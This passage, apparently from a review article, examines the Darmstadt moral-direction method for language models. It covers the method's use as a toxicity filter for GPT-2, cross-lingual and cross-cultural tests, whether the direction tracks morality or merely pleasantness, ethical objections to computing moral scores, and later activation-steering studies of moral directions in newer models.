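The filter also did better than PPLM, which had ten tries too, although Gehman and colleagues ran PPLM on only 10,000 of the prompts. The filter's lead over DAPT is much less certain, because by the same calculation DAPT's 0.58 could be as low as 0.29 with ten tries, about the same as the filter's score.

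### What the toxicity scores leave out

All these figures depend on Perspective's ratings. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with the tool 80% of the time, compared with 88% for human-written texts. They also noted that such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of texts that mention minorities or use African American English. A filter could therefore get a better result partly by avoiding such texts. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may be biased.

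The tool also changes over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rated the 100,000 prompts again and found 49% fewer toxic ones than in 2020. They warn against comparing new ratings with old ones. Schramowski and colleagues calculated the competing methods' results from data that Gehman and colleagues had released, and generated their own texts later. If the released data contained the old ratings, some of the filter's advantage could come from changes in the tool.

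A low toxicity rating doesn't make a text harmless either. Given a prompt beginning "So if you grab a woman by the", the filtered model continued with "waist" and a description of kissing her, even at the strictest threshold. Perspective rated the continuation 0.42, so it counted as non-toxic.

The results also do not show how well the filtered text reads. Gehman and colleagues checked that their detoxified models still predicted ordinary text reasonably well, but Schramowski and colleagues report no comparable measure of fluency. Their samples suggest that fluency is worth measuring. When the prompt was a sentence about being 99 percent sure that someone was "being an", the model at the strictest threshold produced "angel in my life". Plain GPT-2 often produces rambling text too, so only a systematic comparison could show whether the filter makes it worse.

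### Which models it can be used with

TU Darmstadt's *Tactful machines* (2022), the university's announcement of the paper, presents the method as applicable to any language model and quotes Schramowski as saying, "We don't need access to the parameters of the model". This is an advantage over DAPT, which has to retrain the model, and PPLM, which needs a new classifier for each model. But the filter needs the list of candidate words at every step. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service that took text and returned text, so the group could not apply the filter to it.

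Since 2022, much larger models that follow instructions have replaced GPT-2. Researchers now also look for moral directions inside the model that writes the text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes adding such a direction to a model's internal activations to see whether the model behaves differently.

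## Later tests and criticism

The 2022 paper compared BERT's moral scores with people's answers to short questions in English. Later researchers tried the method in other languages and on norms from other countries. Critics questioned whether the direction measures morality and whether anyone should compute such scores.

### Whose morality the score reflects

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), by Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, tested the moral direction in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting were among the co-authors, but Turan was not. To find out whether a multilingual model imposes English-speaking norms on other languages, the group compared one such model, XLM-R, with five single-language models.

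They machine-translated the verbs and question templates, found the moral direction in each model, and compared the scores with the answers of Turan's online participants. They first made sentence embeddings by averaging a model's word embeddings, which mostly failed. They then trained the models further on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one implies or contradicts the other. The table gives the correlations with the human answers.

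| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, averaged words | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, averaged words | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The improvement complicates the idea that models learn norms from text alone. The sentence version of BERT in the 2022 paper also had this kind of extra training. The labels aren't about morality, but people supplied them, and learning to spot contradictions could well push "help" and "harm" apart. The Chinese model reached 0.70 without the extra training, so it isn't always necessary.

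The high correlations in all five languages are hard to interpret. The online sample included nobody from the Czech Republic or an Arabic-speaking country, so the Arabic scores agree mainly with the answers of people in Brazil, India, Britain and the United States. Arabic texts may express similar norms about killing and greeting, or the method may miss what is distinctive in those texts. Hämmerl and colleagues note that the Darmstadt phrases were not designed to reveal cultural differences.

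The scores showed some sign of English influence. The correlation between the German and English scores was 0.89 in the single-language models and 0.95 within XLM-R, and the correlation between Chinese and English rose from 0.91 to 0.94. But the correlation between Arabic and Czech fell from 0.89 to 0.78. XLM-R was trained on less text in these two languages than in the other three, so poor coverage is a more likely explanation for the drop than culture.

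A test on film subtitles revealed cruder errors. A sentence and its translation should get similar scores, so the group inspected the 500 pairs with the largest differences in each comparison. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") got 0.90. Czech sentences containing the word for "crowbar" scored very high, and those containing the word for "generous" scored below zero. Because these examples come from the pairs with the largest differences, they don't show how often such errors occur.

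The most direct test of cultural differences used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Hämmerl and colleagues simplified the questions, removed negations and reworded further items that came out with the wrong sign. Even with these changes, no model matched the average human pattern from the Czech Republic, Germany, the United States or China. The human data were also an unreliable standard, since the samples were mostly educated and left-leaning. Differences between individuals or political camps seemed larger than differences between the three Western countries.

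Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, stayed with English-language models but asked them about particular countries. They used the World Values Survey, which covers 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and a Pew survey of eight topics in 40 countries. For BERT, they added a country's name to a phrase such as "getting a divorce" and calculated its position on the Darmstadt moral direction. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they compared five pairs of opposite endings, such as "is always justifiable" and "is never justifiable":

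score = average of log(*P*(last word of positive ending) / *P*(last word of negative ending))

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to the word, given all the text before it. A positive score means the model favours the approving endings.

On the original Darmstadt questions, this score correlated with human answers at 0.85 for GPT-3, compared with 0.79 for BERT's moral direction. On the country-by-country data, GPT-3's correlation dropped to 0.41 for the World Values Survey and 0.50 for Pew. The largest GPT-2 model's correlations were 0.21 and 0.47. Ramezani and Xu single out GPT-2 and BERT as especially inaccurate.

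Part of the drop comes from the change in topics, not from culture. Most people everywhere condemn murder, but people disagree about divorce and abortion even within one country. Stronger evidence of a cultural gap is that, on the same survey topics, the models did better for rich Western countries than for the rest of the world. For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than the people surveyed there did. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable than people did.

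Ramezani and Xu improved the match by training GPT-2 on survey answers. Its correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on unseen combinations of topic and country, and from 0.29 to 0.51 on entirely new topics. But its correlation on the Darmstadt questions fell from 0.80 to about 0.71. Schramowski and colleagues had already warned that BERT may reflect one group's norms, and these results support that warning. The strong correlations in their paper are best read as agreement on matters that few people dispute.

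### Moral or merely pleasant

The Darmstadt verbs derive from psychologists' lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The 24 positive verbs used to compute the moral direction include "volunteer" and "comfort", but also "relax", "enjoy", "cheer" and "dream", which are pleasant but not especially moral. The negative verbs, such as "murder" and "slander", mostly describe real wrongs, but these are also unpleasant. Sorting these verbs by pleasantness would therefore produce much the same direction as sorting them by morality.

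Context can reverse a verb's score, as it does for "killing time" and "helping a thief", so the score isn't simply a rating of the verb. It could still be a rating of the whole phrase's tone, because "thief" is an unpleasant word and "time" is not. A better test would use phrases in which unpleasant words make an action more acceptable. Schramowski and colleagues report two candidates, though they don't discuss them as such a test.

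| Action | Moral score | Darmstadt answers | Online answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Giving self-defence as the reason made a gun more acceptable to both groups but lowered BERT's score. Giving hunting as the reason made it much more acceptable to the Darmstadt group and no less acceptable to the online group, but the score fell again. A measure of tone would also fall in both cases, because both reasons bring violence to mind. Two phrases about guns are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier failure of the Moral Choice Machine, which rated "harm people" as acceptable when a string of kind adjectives was added.

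The results for subtitles are similar. A single-language English model gave "They're dying to meet you" a score of 0.73, but Hämmerl and colleagues argue that it should score about zero because it expresses warmth rather than a moral judgement.

The best evidence that the moral score measures more than tone comes from the pairs of sentences on which it was right 84% of the time. In one pair, someone shoots a gun either at a paper target or at a person 100 feet away. The word "person" isn't unpleasant, so the two would be hard to separate by tone alone. Other pairs are easier, such as hiding during a game and hiding from a partner who is angry about cheating. The paper gives only the overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the correct answers needed more than tone.

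Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed an experiment for this kind of problem. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence, and a third group contrasted better and worse situations in which there was no conduct to judge. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

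The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on these phrases. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words, and had already identified the ten heads in each model with the clearest influence on moral answers. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed.

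These "moral" heads were just as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Without the word "morally", their share was also the same for phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person. In all 14 models, adding a single direction to the internal activations shifted moral, other normative and purely descriptive answers.

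The models did hold information about which standard applied. When asked what kind of matter a phrase described, they favoured the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. But this had little influence on their moral answers. Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction that carried this information in eight smaller models, and in seven the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2% to 11%.

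BERT was not among the models tested, so this is indirect evidence about the Darmstadt direction. It suggests that a direction can predict and even change moral answers without being specific to morality, so "evaluative direction" may be a more accurate name. The scores could still have some value as a guide to moral opinion, since psychologists also disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement or use the same general one to judge both theft and bad manners.

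### Whether anyone should produce such scores

A moral score may be a poor idea even if it is accurate. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. They mainly criticise Delphi, a 2021 system trained on crowdworkers' judgements to answer moral questions. They mention the Darmstadt papers only once, as research into what language models already represent about morality, which they distinguish from systems that issue prescriptions.

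Some of their objections to Delphi also apply to the Darmstadt work. One is that the word "should" is ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question. Delphi mixed these up, for instance by calling it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy. The Darmstadt questions have the same weakness because they mix duty with manners and prudence.

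Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, but the answer to a moral question can't be checked by measurement, and a majority can be prejudiced. They cite hostility to Roma people in Europe as an example. They add that moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, depends on people being able to dispute the prevailing view. With BERT, the averaging is harder to see because nobody votes. Presumably the people who wrote the most text have the most influence, and they never agreed to act as moral judges or to take responsibility for the result.

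Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, criticise the Darmstadt papers more directly. They surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 didn't define their terms. They credit the 2022 paper with defining morality, but list it among 11 works that start from descriptive or applied ethics and then make normative judgements about new cases. The philosophical objection is that what people do or say doesn't establish what they ought to do.

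Vida and colleagues also criticise the Darmstadt papers for relying on atomic actions. The group did use such actions to find the moral direction, but the user study also included phrases with context. Even so, a phrase such as "helping a thief" leaves out most of what a person would want to know before judging.

Schramowski and colleagues say that they only describe norms and that nobody should take moral advice from a model, which answers part of this criticism. A researcher can report that English texts tend to condemn stealing without endorsing that view, just as a pollster can report opinions without sharing them. This is convincing as a defence of the measurements.

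It doesn't cover the text filter. The filter's stated aim is to produce text that "does not violate our norms", and the paper describes the strictest threshold as a test of "further enforcing normative topics". When a program deletes words because of their moral score, the score works as a rule. Alfie raises a similar problem because it gives the public yes or no answers to moral questions.

The rule could produce odd results with the paper's own scores. "Eating meat" scores −0.6, below even the loosest threshold of −0.5, although neither group of participants condemned it. "Helping old people" (0.1) and "having savings" (0.2) fall below the strictest threshold of 0.5. The filter scores the whole text so far, so it wouldn't necessarily block these phrases, but their low scores make blocking more likely.

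In the filter's defence, every filter, even a list of banned words, enforces some norm, and leaving GPT-2 unfiltered means accepting more abuse. Talat and colleagues don't oppose safety measures, which they compare to seat belts because seat belts protect people without any understanding of ethics. A filter aimed only at insults and threats would fit that comparison. But the moral direction also covers diet and saving, and steering people's text on those subjects is much harder to justify.

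### Moral directions in newer models

Recent studies support the idea that models represent moral judgements along directions, though they find these directions in other ways. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used sentences about 48 good and 48 bad actions. At each layer of a model, they took the average internal activation for each set and subtracted one from the other:

*v* = average for good actions − average for bad actions

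This method uses moral labels from the start, unlike the Darmstadt method. The researchers used it to calculate a moral direction in nine open models, then tested the direction on 464 scenarios that people had rated. The scenarios' positions along the direction correlated significantly with the human ratings.

They then tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad actions, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), while Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77.

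Qwen's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's, and grammar hardly affected them, but morality influenced its ratings of grammar and price. The large closed models didn't confuse grammar with morality in this way.

To find out whether the moral direction influences a model's answers, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the model was working. With *v* scaled to length 1, an activation *x* became

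*x* − 2(*x* · *v*)*v*

Subtracting (*x* · *v*)*v* once would remove the moral component, and subtracting it twice reverses that component. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation with human moral ratings from 0.92 to as little as 0.68. It also raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

This goes further than the correlations in the 2022 paper because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. The researchers reversed the component because removing it gave unreliable results, but a reversal is a more drastic change and harder to interpret. Their control tasks, such as rating the size of animals, also can't rule out that the direction reflects general pleasantness rather than morality, since sentences about good deeds are usually more pleasant than sentences about crimes.

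Cho and colleagues do not mention the Darmstadt papers in their main text, and Liga and colleagues do not mention them in their review of earlier work. Both groups' results therefore support the idea of a moral direction more than the Darmstadt method of finding it from 64 verbs.

Other work suggests that one line is too simple. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes six linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each learn one direction. They cover care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. They have something in common but are far from identical. A single line through the middle of six such directions would have an average cosine similarity to them of

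√((1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6) ≈ 0.62

so it would capture part of each and miss a good deal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports clearly separable directions, and presents them as support for theories on which morality has several foundations and is not only about harm.

Dilemmas are particularly hard to capture with a single score. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the direction for a dilemma partly combined the directions of the two conflicting values, but most of its variance was specific to the conflict. A line from "don't" to "do" can't represent this structure. An action that is both loyal and unfair might score close to zero, the same as an action with no moral significance.
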